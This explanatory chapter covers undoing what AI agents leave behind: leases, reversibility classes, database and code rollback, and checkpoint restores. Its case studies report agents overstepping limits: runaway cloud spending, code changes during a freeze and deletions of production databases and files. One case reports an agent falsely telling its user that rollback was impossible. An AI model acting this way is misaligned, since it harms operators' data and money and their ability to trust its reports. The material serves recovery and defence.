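In May 2026 an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent decided it needed five large servers with 48 processors each, along with other equipment. It then applied its CloudFormation template repeatedly, duplicating the whole system. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. People in the DN42 community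 estimated that a $5-a-month server could have run the scan.

A budget alert would probably not have helped much, because AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. If the agent spent the $6,531 evenly over 24 hours, it would have passed a $100 limit in about 22 minutes, but the alert might have arrived the next day. CloudTrail records server launches within minutes, so InfoQ recommends alerts on launches instead of spending. It also recommends rules that stop an agent's account from launching expensive kinds of server.

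Even an alert within the hour can be too slow. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, summarises a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent at a financial company came across a corrupted record, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the problem and made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. Churchill argues for a spending limit that the system checks before each paid request, which would have stopped the agent early on.

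Amazon's own overspend built up much more slowly. The company accidentally spent $1.8 million using Anthropic's Claude for a routine coding task. *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* (Morales, 2026) puts the overspend at 860%, which implies a budget of less than $200,000. According to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026), nobody noticed for nearly five months, far longer than a one-day delay in billing data can explain. The money was spent on using the model, so there were no leftover servers to find.

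A forgotten key can cost as much as a forgotten server. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month but was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its keys and used them to run AI models. No agent caused that loss, but a key that an agent leaves behind can be stolen and used in the same way.

### Leases

A *lease* is access, or a resource, that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. A leftover server or key with a lease lasts only until the lease expires, rather than until somebody remembers to remove it. If a group of servers costs $12 an hour and has a four-hour lease, it can cost at most $48 after the last renewal.

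Cloud providers already offer leases for some kinds of access. For example, when an outside company works in a customer's AWS account under temporary delegation, its sessions end automatically after a period the customer approves, and the customer can end them sooner, according to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*. Google Cloud lets an organisation set a time limit on new service account keys. For servers, the operator usually needs a separate program to find expired leases and shut down the servers they cover.

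A lease on a credential doesn't limit the resources an agent creates with it. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) quotes the agent as saying that its AWS key would expire the following week. That would have ended the agent's access through the key, but the servers it had created needed their own leases, because they would otherwise have kept running and costing money.

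If a scheduled job renews the lease, the lease can continue indefinitely after the agent stops. If the agent renews the lease, stopping the agent ends it. This is normally the intent, but it can also remove something customers rely on.

Suppose an agent renews the certificate that proves to browsers that a shop's website is genuine. An employee stops the agent, and everything works normally for six weeks. Then the certificate expires and browsers start warning customers not to visit the site, but by then few people will think to connect the problem with the agent.

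As soon as the agent stops, the operator should list everything it was renewing and either assign each item a new owner or decide to let it lapse. A server's lease can end in two stages, with the server stopping on the expiry date and its data being deleted a week or two later. An accidental lapse then causes an outage that someone can fix in minutes, rather than a permanent loss of data. Short leases limit waste but leave less time to notice a failed renewal, so anything customers use should have a longer lease and a warning before it ends.

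### The online shop's keys and servers

The four servers that the shop's agent left running together cost $12 an hour, which would come to $576 over a weekend and $8,640 over 30 days. The session token remains valid for 11.5 hours after the halt, until 01:30.

The employee should start with the token, because dealing with it may take only a minute. If the service that accepts the token checks permissions at every request, the employee can deny those permissions and wait a few minutes for the change to spread. If the token is self-contained and the service keeps no list of cancelled tokens, the employee must choose between replacing the signing key, which logs out everyone else, and leaving the token valid until 01:30. Waiting is reasonable if the token can only read product descriptions, but it is worth logging everyone out if the token can issue refunds.

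The API key needs more care because the code that the agent deployed at 13:40 may be using it to process orders. If so, disabling the key would stop the shop from taking orders. The employee should create a replacement, switch the code to it, and then disable the old key. If the old key behaves like the Google keys that Leon tested, it could keep working for about 20 minutes after it is disabled. The employee should also search the audit log for anything created with either credential, including after 14:00.

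Suppose the log shows that three of the four servers were for a test and the fourth now supplies the product photos on the shop's website. The employee can then stop the three test servers and save copies of their disks, which lowers the hourly cost from $12 to $3, plus a little for storage. The fourth should stay on, with a named employee who owns it and renews its lease.

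## Sorting the changes by whether they can be undone

An agent's changes remain after the operator has ended its jobs and withdrawn its access. The operator can fully reverse some of them and offset others, but some are permanent. Sorting the changes before undoing any helps protect other people's work, because reversing a change they have built on can destroy it.

### The three classes

Suppose a system is in state *S*, and an action *a* changes it to *a*(*S*).

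- The action is *reversible* if some further action *a*⁻¹ restores the prior state exactly, so that *a*⁻¹(*a*(*S*)) = *S*.
- It is *compensable* if nothing restores *S*, but some further action *c* leads to a state *c*(*a*(*S*)) that is different from *S* and still acceptable.
- It is *irreversible* if neither *a*⁻¹ nor *c* exists.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses similar definitions and adds a class for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the folder. Booking a ticket is compensable if the airline will cancel it for a fee. Deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible.

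Whether a change has an exact inverse depends partly on whether it destroys information. If an agent converts a list of prices from dollars to cents, anyone can recover the old prices by dividing by 100. If the agent rounds them to whole dollars, $19.60 and $20.40 both become $20, and the old prices can be recovered only from a record kept somewhere else.

The notation *a*⁻¹, for the operation that undoes *a*, makes undoing look simpler than it is. Even and Spelt point out in *Compensation methods to support generic graph editing* that it ignores an operation's inputs, results and side effects. In one of their examples, an operation adds a link to a set. If the set already contains the link, the operation changes nothing, and an "undo" that removes the link deletes something that was there before. Similarly, suppose an agent's log shows that it gave Maria access to the payroll system, but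 she already had access. An employee who reverses this step during cleanup locks her out. An action log should therefore record what each action changed, as well as what the agent requested.

A compensable action always leaves some loss, such as the cancellation fee. Zhai and colleagues argue that no better model or plan can avoid this loss once the agent has acted. That follows almost directly from the definitions, but it implies that the way to reduce the loss is to give agents better tools, such as a booking service with free cancellation, or to put off the irreversible steps until the end of a task.

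Like stopping an agent, rewinding its conversation to an earlier point doesn't undo its actions. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface for agents that operate ordinary applications, and warn in *Task-State Governance* that a checkpoint in the interface "is not time travel". The interface labels each action with one of the three classes and offers only the recovery steps that the applications support. In a study with 37 people, it increased their trust and their sense of control over recovery compared with another interface, although the agent's results were the same in both.

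### Where the classes come from

Database engineers faced this problem decades before AI agents existed. A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all, such as taking $50 from one account and adding it to another. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea to contract law, where the parties to a bad but valid contract have to correct it with further transactions. Similarly, bookkeepers never alter an entry and correct a mistake by adding a new one.

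Gray sorted the actions within a transaction into three kinds. *Unprotected* actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need to be undone. *Protected* actions, such as ordinary changes to records, can and must be undone by the database if the transaction fails. *Real* actions, such as dispensing cash, can't be undone. To reverse protected actions, a database can keep a log of how to undo each one. Gray compared this log to the string that Theseus unwound on his way into the Labyrinth and followed back out.

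In Gray's account, the database can erase a wrong salary payment only until the transaction is complete. After that, a company that has underpaid someone has to make a second payment. Gray called this a *compensating transaction*, a new action that offsets an earlier completed one.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) deals with transactions whose results other transactions have already used. Undoing the first transaction would mean undoing those that relied on it, then those that relied on them, which database engineers call *cascading aborts*. A compensating transaction corrects the first one without undoing the others. Compensation in their model ranges from an ordinary undo to steps designed for a particular application.

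Even and Spelt restate the first rule of the 1990 paper. If a compensation *C* comes immediately after a transaction *T*, it must restore the original state *S*, so that *C*(*T*(*S*)) = *S*. Compensation therefore reverses the transaction exactly if nobody has acted in between.

If somebody has changed the same record since the agent did, the result of undoing the agent's change depends on what they did. Suppose a shop has 100 kettles and an agent wrongly adds 20 to the stock record. A customer then buys 5, which leaves 115 on record. Subtracting 20 gives 95, which is what the record would show if the agent had never acted. This works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order.

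Suppose the agent wrongly raises a price from $40 to $50, and an employee then adds 10%, making it $55. Subtracting the agent's $10 gives $45, but without the agent the price would have been $44. A system described by Even and Spelt avoids this problem by requiring the later operations to be independent of the one it undoes.

*Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey, finds many formal approaches to compensation but no accepted standard.

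### Conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, apply these ideas to the tools that agents use. They hold that exact restoration has three requirements:

1. A complete record of the prior state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever is restoring the state can already write it back, without needing anyone else's help.
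3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the first requirement. It may show what a web page used to contain, but it doesn't give the reader permission to edit the page, and it has no effect on visitors who have already read the new version.

Waghmare and Sufi then define five *Reversibility Classes*, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

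| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Meets all three requirements | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
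| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Closing a browser tab that may hold unsaved text | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or offset | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without approval |

An action with several effects gets the class of its worst effect. An unfamiliar tool counts as R4 unless a trusted description of it supports a lower class.

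R1, R2 and R4 roughly match the three classes defined above, while R3 depends largely on who does the recovery. Waghmare and Sufi judge an action by what the party that took it could restore without help. An agent may be unable to restore a permission that an administrator can restore in seconds. An operator with full access can therefore reverse some R3 actions.

The two sets of definitions differ on email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the message later. For cleanup, it makes more sense to go by what the email contained. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of another customer's medical history. A leaked password falls in between, because the reader can't unlearn it, but changing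 it makes the old one useless if nobody has used it yet.

### How much ratings differ

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The tools came from 20 MCP servers, programs that each offer a set of tools. In the draft ratings, made with AI assistance, 333 tools are in R0. Of the other 203, which change something, 115 are in R4, 39 in R3, 18 in R2 and 31 in R1. These counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool, and an agent may edit a thousand files for every message it sends.

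MCP tools can also carry labels that indicate whether they only read, whether they may destroy something and whether they reach outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for the 481 tools they could compare. The result differed from their own rating for 118 tools, with the labels implying a stricter class for 85 and a more lenient one for 33. Ten tools that they rated irreversible had a read-only label. The labels cannot express compensation, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison were bound to differ.

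Sufi then reviewed 150 of the 536 tools and settled on a rating for 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had put in R1, and Sufi left only one of them there.

This doesn't show that half the draft ratings are wrong. For 139 of the tools, an AI proposed the ratings and Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, approved them in batches. At least one proposal was wrong because it overlooked an option that let a search tool write to a file. There was no second reviewer.

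The reasons for the differences are more informative than the match rate. Two people who agree about what a tool does can still rate it differently because they make different assumptions about whether outsiders would see the change, who would carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for possible failures. For example, editing a shared document may automatically notify everyone who follows it. The draft ratings ignore such notifications, so a reviewer who counts them will choose a higher class.

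### Working out the undo before acting

A system can look for a way to undo a particular action before the agent takes it, instead of giving each tool a fixed class. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate, *POLAR*, that does this. A person first writes down how to undo or offset what each tool does. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR reads the current state of the database, works backwards from the proposed action to build a sequence of undo steps, and scores each step.

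| What the written rules give for the action | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | *w* |
| It is reversible while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool offsets it at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here *w* is the rule writer's confidence in the rule, at most 1. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, a compensable step scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a single email to an outsider reduces the sequence's score to 0. POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 or it finds no complete sequence.

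Writing the rules requires care. Kang and colleagues treat rebooking a cancelled flight as compensation rather than an exact reversal, because the new booking has a new number.

They tested POLAR on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, using six models. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. On the retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, one of them by 0.24.

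POLAR blocked 1,745 actions. In 910 cases it found no undo sequence, and in 833 the action would have had an outside effect. Some of the blocked actions may have been the right thing to do, even if they were hard to undo. The most frequently blocked retail actions included returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for.

On the airline tasks, POLAR may have helped by stopping a weak agent from changing bookings, rather than by searching for undo sequences. In a separate test with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact reversals. The airline rules contain none, so this was close to blocking every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and the researchers did not run the undo sequences in these tests to check that they worked.

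Using Waghmare and Sufi's classes to decide which actions need a person's approval did not save work either. When they replayed 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack, the classes would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

The undo sequence may be more useful for cleanup than the veto. If POLAR saved each sequence in the action log, an operator who stopped the agent would have a draft list of undo steps. The operator would still have to check the list, because POLAR prepares each sequence before the action and other people may have changed the same records since.

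### One deletion, several classes

A class describes an action in its circumstances, so a rating for a tool can only be a guess about how agents will use it. Suppose an agent deletes one order from a shop's database at 13:00. The command could be identical in all of these cases:

- **No copy exists.** The deletion is irreversible, unless someone can piece the order together from other sources, such as the confirmation email.
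- **A backup from 12:55 contains the order.** If nothing happened to the order in those five minutes, the deletion is reversible.
- **The last backup ran at midnight, and the customer changed the delivery address at 09:00.** The backup has the old address, so the deletion is at best compensable.
- **The database keeps deleted orders for 30 days.** The deletion is reversible during that period and may be irreversible the day after.
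- **The warehouse's program reads the orders at 13:30 and skips the missing one.** An employee can restore the record exactly, but the parcel is now late. The shop may be able to make up for this with express delivery.
- **A colleague notices the gap at 13:45 and enters the order again.** Restoring the original now creates a duplicate, and the customer may get two kettles.

Waghmare and Sufi found similar variation in tests. They typed text into web pages, closed the tabs without submitting it, and reopened them with each browser's reopen command. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers, while text that the page had saved after every keystroke came back in all three. The tests used only two short drafts, so they show that the outcome can vary but not how often people lose text.

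Another of their tests reveals a weakness in the formal definition. A tool created a database table, and a row was later added to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its starting state, which is a perfect undo under the definition, but it also destroyed the new row. The row is a *later change*, a legitimate change that someone else makes to the same thing after the agent has changed it. Before restoring anything, the operator should look for later changes and find a way to keep them.

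Rating tools in advance is still useful. Before an agent acts, nobody knows who will read the result or what will change afterwards, so it makes sense to assume something close to the worst. The operator can also lower an action's class beforehand. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an action with a higher class can count as R1 if the system first confirms that it has saved a copy of everything the action will change. If the copy fails, the original class applies. A copy never lowers the class of a disclosure, because it can't make outsiders forget what they have learned.

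After a halt, the operator can find out which backups exist, who has read what, and what has changed since, and should use those facts to reclassify each action.

The class also doesn't measure how much harm a change does. An email with the correct delivery date is irreversible and needs no cleanup. A wrong charge is compensable, but the customer may be unable to pay rent until the refund arrives.

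### Classifying the online shop's changes

This table classifies what the shop's agent left behind, as of 14:00. It assumes the employee has administrator access to all the shop's systems.

| Change | Class at 14:00 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 260 emails still in the queue | Reversible | Nobody has received them, and the employee can delete them |
| 40 emails already sent | Compensable or irreversible | A correction can fix a wrong refund amount, but not the disclosure of another customer's private details |
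| Hourly price-update job | Reversible if it has not run yet | Deleting the schedule is enough; after a run, customers may have paid the wrong price and be owed refunds |
| Three test servers | Compensable | Deleting them stops the charges, but the shop still owes up to $9 for the past hour |
| Server that supplies product photos | Compensable | The website needs the photos, so the employee has to move them before deleting the server |
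| API key | Reversible if nobody has used it | Disabling it leaves no working key, as before; each action taken with it needs its own class |
| Session token | Reversible or compensable | Reversible if the employee can block this token alone; otherwise, ending it early means logging everyone out |
| Open database port | Reversible setting; possible irreversible disclosure | Closing the port restores the setting, but not the secrecy of any data that someone copied after 13:20 |
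| New code | Reversible if the shop kept the old version | The employee can deploy the old version again; orders that the new code has handled need separate checks |
| 12,000 rewritten order records | Probably compensable | Customers and staff have had 20 minutes to change orders, so simply restoring an older copy could lose their changes; with no copy, any information that the rewrite discarded may be gone for good |
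| Package version 2.4.1 | Compensable or irreversible | A corrected version can replace faulty code, but nobody can recall a password or customer data from copies that people have downloaded |

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts all changes to credentials in R3, so the API key and the session token would be R3. The 40 emails and the package would be R4 whatever they contained.

Several of these changes will get harder to undo while the employee works through the list. The queue is still sending emails, and the price job may run. Each new order makes the old copy of the records less complete, and each download of the package creates another copy that the shop can't reach. The three test servers can wait until evening because they will be just as easy to delete then.

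## Rolling back code, deployments and data

Once the operator has sorted the agent's changes, they can start undoing the ones that have a way back. For software in live use, a sensible order is:

1. Freeze deployments, so that no new version goes live during the cleanup.
2. Find the last *known-good state*, a saved version that the operator trusts to predate the agent's changes.
3. Choose between *reverting*, which means going back to the earlier code, and *fixing forward*, which means writing new code that corrects the problem.
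4. Deploy the chosen version.
5. Repair the data.

The operator repairs the data last because the agent's code, if it is still running, could damage the records again. If the code is damaging records now, the operator should first take the affected part of the service offline.

### Freezing deployments and finding a good version

At many companies, a system automatically builds and deploys a new version whenever a programmer merges a change into the main copy of the code. If a colleague merges a spelling correction during the cleanup, the system also deploys any of the agent's code that is still in the main copy.

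A freeze should therefore be enforced by a setting in the deployment system or by removing permissions, not by instructions alone. In July 2025, SaaStr, a company that runs a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The company warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but the agent still changed code during the freeze.

To find the known-good state, the operator can look up the agent's first change in the action log and take the last version from before it. The last version that seemed to work may be too recent, because some faults take days to show. The code and the data can also have different known-good states, as in Yan's case of the stray character that had already reached the backups. The old version also has to be able to run, and it may need a key that the operator has just revoked.

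Programmers usually keep code in Git, a program that stores a project's history as a series of saved changes called *commits*. Git's revert command adds a commit that undoes an earlier one and keeps all later commits. Its reset command moves the project back to an earlier commit and removes the later ones from the history.

Resetting is risky when several people share the code. In one test, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent make a commit and then had a contributor add another. The documented undo, which goes back one commit, removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's, though the contributor's file was still on the disk. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest blocked the undo and left it for a person to sort out.

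### Reverting or fixing forward

Reverting is usually faster and safer than fixing forward, because the old version has already run in production. It works best when the agent's change is recent and nobody has built on it. Fixing forward makes more sense if colleagues' later code depends on the change, if the old code can no longer read the database, or if the change also closed a security hole. But someone then has to write and test new code in a hurry.

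Either way, changing the source code changes only text. Suppose an agent changes a shop's code to store prices in cents instead of dollars, and converts every price in the database. An employee reverts the change half an hour later. The main copy of the code is back to normal, but:

- The servers keep running the cents version until someone builds and deploys the old one.
- The database still has the new column that the agent added for cents.
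- The prices are still in cents, so when the old code goes live, it reads 4000 as $4,000 and charges that for a $40 kettle.
- Products that staff added during the half hour have a price in cents and never had one in dollars.

A database's *schema* is its structure of tables and columns, and a *migration* is a script that changes the schema. Programmers often write a second script to reverse each migration, but it restores only the structure, not the data. If a migration deleted a column of phone numbers, the reverse script creates an empty column. Reversing a migration that added a column deletes everything people have entered in that column since.

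A safer method spreads the change over several deployments:

1. Add the new column and leave the old one alone.
2. Deploy code that writes to both columns, and copy the existing values across.
3. Switch the code to reading the new column.
4. Delete the old column a few weeks later.

The operator can go back to the old code at any time before the fourth step, because the old column is still up to date. The fourth step most needs a person's approval because it is the only one that destroys anything.

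Migrations are also an unreliable record of what a database contains. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports a July 2026 case in which a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a migration tool that empties a scratch database before replaying the migrations, but gave it the live database instead. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two disappeared completely because the project's outdated migrations had never described them. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild the site.

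### Snapshots and point-in-time recovery

A *snapshot* is a copy of a database or disk as it was at one moment. The hosting company Railway can take one every day, week or month. According to Railway's *Backups*, it keeps daily snapshots for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. A customer with only daily snapshots can lose up to 24 hours of work by restoring the latest one.

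*Point-in-time recovery* is more precise. The database system logs every change in order. To restore the database, it starts from a full copy and replays the log up to a chosen moment. The online shop could start from its midnight copy and replay everything up to 13:39:59, one second before the agent rewrote the order records. This works only if the log has no gaps, and only as far back as the company keeps the log.

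Both methods discard everything that happened after the chosen moment. If at 14:30 the shop restored its database to 13:39:59, it would undo the agent's rewrite but also lose every order customers placed in the past 50 minutes. It is better to restore the old data into a separate copy and then move only the needed records into the live database.

Some providers make this easier than others. When a customer restores a backup, Railway puts it on a new volume (a virtual disk) and keeps the previous volume, but removes all backups newer than the one restored. An operator who is unsure which backup is clean should therefore make separate copies of the newer ones first, or start with the newest.

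### Keeping later changes

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole saved file. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent did. The third was a *three-way merge*, which compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. Each method gave the same result on all four versions of the file they tried it on.

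| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Removed the agent's edit | Removed the agent's edit | Removed the agent's edit |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Removed both edits | Left the file for a person | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one |
| Someone edited the same line | Removed both edits | Left the file for a person | Left the file for a person |

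As with the deleted database table described earlier, restoring the whole file brought back the starting state exactly but destroyed any later work.

The same logic works for a database record. For each field, let *B* be the value before the agent's change, *A* the value just after it, and *N* the value now.

- If *N* = *A*, nobody has changed the field since, so restore *B*.
- If *A* = *B*, the agent didn't change the field, so keep *N*.
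- If *N* = *B*, someone has already put the old value back, so leave it.
- If all three differ, a person has to decide.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested a simpler version on SQLite, a small database program. Its usual undo command cancels an unfinished transaction, so it couldn't reverse the agent's update, which was already complete. Instead, they wrote a reverse update that puts the old value back only if the row still has the agent's value. It restored the row when nobody had touched it, and also when someone had changed a different row. When someone had changed the same row, the reverse update matched no rows and the later value stayed.

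These were tiny tests, and the later edits always came before the undo started. In real use, someone may edit a record while the operator is restoring it. A conditional update helps here too, because a database can check the condition and write the value as one step. A script that reads all the records first and writes them back a minute later can overwrite edits made in between.

A merge doesn't check whether two edits make sense together. If the agent changed an order's currency from dollars to euros and an employee then changed the amount to match, the merge restores dollars but keeps the euro amount, because it handles the two fields separately. The operator should treat such fields as a single unit.

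### The online shop's 12,000 orders

At 13:40 the shop's agent deployed new code that rewrote 12,000 order records. Suppose the rewrite shortened the delivery addresses and dropped the flat numbers. By the time the employee is ready to repair the records at 14:30, staff have edited 150 of them.

The employee freezes deployments and restores the previous version of the code, which can still read the records because the schema hasn't changed. They save a copy of the orders as they are now, in case the repair goes wrong, and use point-in-time recovery to make two more copies, one from just before the rewrite and one from just after it. They can now compare three versions of every order.

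For 11,850 of the orders, the current record is identical to the one the agent left, so the employee can restore the old address directly. They use a conditional update, which changes an order only if its record is still identical and returns the number of orders changed. If that number is 11,847, three more orders have changed since the comparison and need to be added to the other 150.

Suppose that in 120 of those 150, staff left the address alone and changed something else, such as the order's status when it shipped. A three-way merge restores the old address and keeps the new status. In the other 30, staff changed the address itself, perhaps because a customer phoned to say the flat number was missing. The employee has to read these, which takes an hour at two minutes each.

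The old copy doesn't include orders placed after 13:40. Those orders should stay where they are, but someone should check that each one has its full address, because the new code handled them for a while.

Repairing a record also doesn't change what people have already done with it. If the warehouse printed a label at 13:55, the parcel has no flat number on it, even though the order record now looks correct. The employee should list every order that shipped between the rewrite and the repair, including those that staff never edited.

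### What agent checkpoints restore

Many coding agents save *checkpoints*, copies of a session that the user can go back to. The contents of a checkpoint vary by product, and a button labeled "rollback" may restore less than the user expects.

Replit's official guide, *Data recovery*, describes separate methods for restoring the development database, which programmers use for testing, and the production database, which holds the live data. Rolling back to a checkpoint restores the app, and also restores the development database if the user selects the additional "Database" option. Point-in-time recovery can restore the production database to a moment within the past 7 days on the cheapest plan listed, or 28 days on the others. The code and the production database have to be restored separately. To return both to the same moment, the user has to restore the database, roll back to the matching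 checkpoint and publish the app again.

Restoring a checkpoint can erase later changes, just as restoring a snapshot does. According to Replit's 2025 documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback also discards the user's own edits since the checkpoint. One user running several agents at once reported on Cursor's forum that undoing one agent's work also undid other agents' work.

A checkpoint can restore only what the harness saved. For example, if the harness copies files only when the agent changes them with the editing tool, it has no copy of an unedited file that the agent deletes with a shell command. Researchers are building systems that save more. *DeltaBox* rolls back files and running processes, and *AgentRewind* saves the agent's conversation and environment together, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026).

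Rewinding an agent doesn't undo its actions on outside systems, as the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, warns. If an agent rented a server after the checkpoint, rewinding removes the agent's memory of renting it, but the server keeps running.

### Why a restored agent may repeat an action

That loss of memory can cause new damage. In an example from *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank transfers the money. The agent then contacts a service that Bob controls, and a malformed reply from the service crashes the agent. The framework restores the last checkpoint, from just before the payment. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it pays again with a new reference number, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

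Banks catch duplicates with reference numbers, which work like the idempotency keys described earlier. This catches retries by an ordinary program, which sends exactly the same request each time. But a language model rewrites the request when it retries, so the check may miss the duplicate. Even at the model's most predictable setting, small rounding differences in the chips can change the text.

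Zheng and colleagues tested this by running Claude Code with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment, the worst place for it, and used only one fairly small model. A stronger model might check the bank's records first, as the strongest models in Li's Limbo tests did after a request timed out. But a restored agent has no record of having sent a request, so it lacks the reason those models had to check.

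Restoring an agent can also bring back approvals it has already used. In a second test, the agent received a single-use approval to delete one customer's data and used it. After a rewind, it had the approval again and no memory of using it, so an employee could direct it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the service checked only the approval's digital signature, but always failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

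The problem is common outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found user reports or official warnings of related faults for every one, including duplicate emails from CrewAI and duplicate card charges from n8n. They propose recording every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a small model would compare each new request with that record. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the stored result instead of repeating the action. The system would block any other request until someone confirmed that the agent was starting a new line of work. They tested the attacks but not this defence, and the comparing model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tests how five frameworks behave when they resume and provides a fix for the component that saves the checkpoints.

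An operator who wants the work to continue should usually start a new session instead of resuming an old checkpoint. They can use the action log to give the new agent a list of every payment, message and order since the task began. If they resume a checkpoint, they should first remove the tools that can spend money or contact people.

### Three deletions and what came back

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Claude Code, September 2026 |
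|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent deleted | 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles | The live database of a company that serves car rental businesses | 48,218 project files and much of their Git history, by the developer's count |
| Where the backups were | In Replit's own rollback system | In the deleted volume; also off-site with the hosting company | No current copy in a remote repository |
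| What came back | The data | A three-month-old copy within about a day; all the data about three days after the deletion | No reported recovery |

After Replit's agent deleted the database in SaaStr's project, it told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin then wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which he recovered the data "manually". SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and that its false answer nearly prevented the recovery. An operator should check whether a rollback is possible with the provider's documentation or support staff, because an agent that can't see the backups may still give a confident answer.

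People can make the same mistake. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 when the agent deleted a storage volume at Railway in nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written about 30 hours later, Crane says that Railway keeps a volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

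PocketOS restored that copy so that its customers could open on Saturday morning, and Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment company, was also still billing newer customers who had no account in the restored database. Restoring one system to an earlier date often causes such mismatches, because the outside systems connected to it keep their current data.

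Railway then found the data. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps off-site disaster backups, whether or not the customer has set up any. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's April 27 post confirming the recovery. By then PocketOS had been working from the old copy for days, so it probably had to merge the recovered data with bookings that staff had entered since.

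Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion, including those made through its API. This would have let Crane undo the deletion at once. But other customers can't count on the off-site backups. When docrocket-mad later asked for help on Railway's forum, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the first reply was that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made backups.

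In the September case, which involved no hosting company, a developer asked Claude Code to update a mirror, a second copy of a project on the same Windows computer. The existing script couldn't do it, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 *junctions*, links that look like folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. The deletion finished in 103 seconds, before the agent told the developer that something was wrong.

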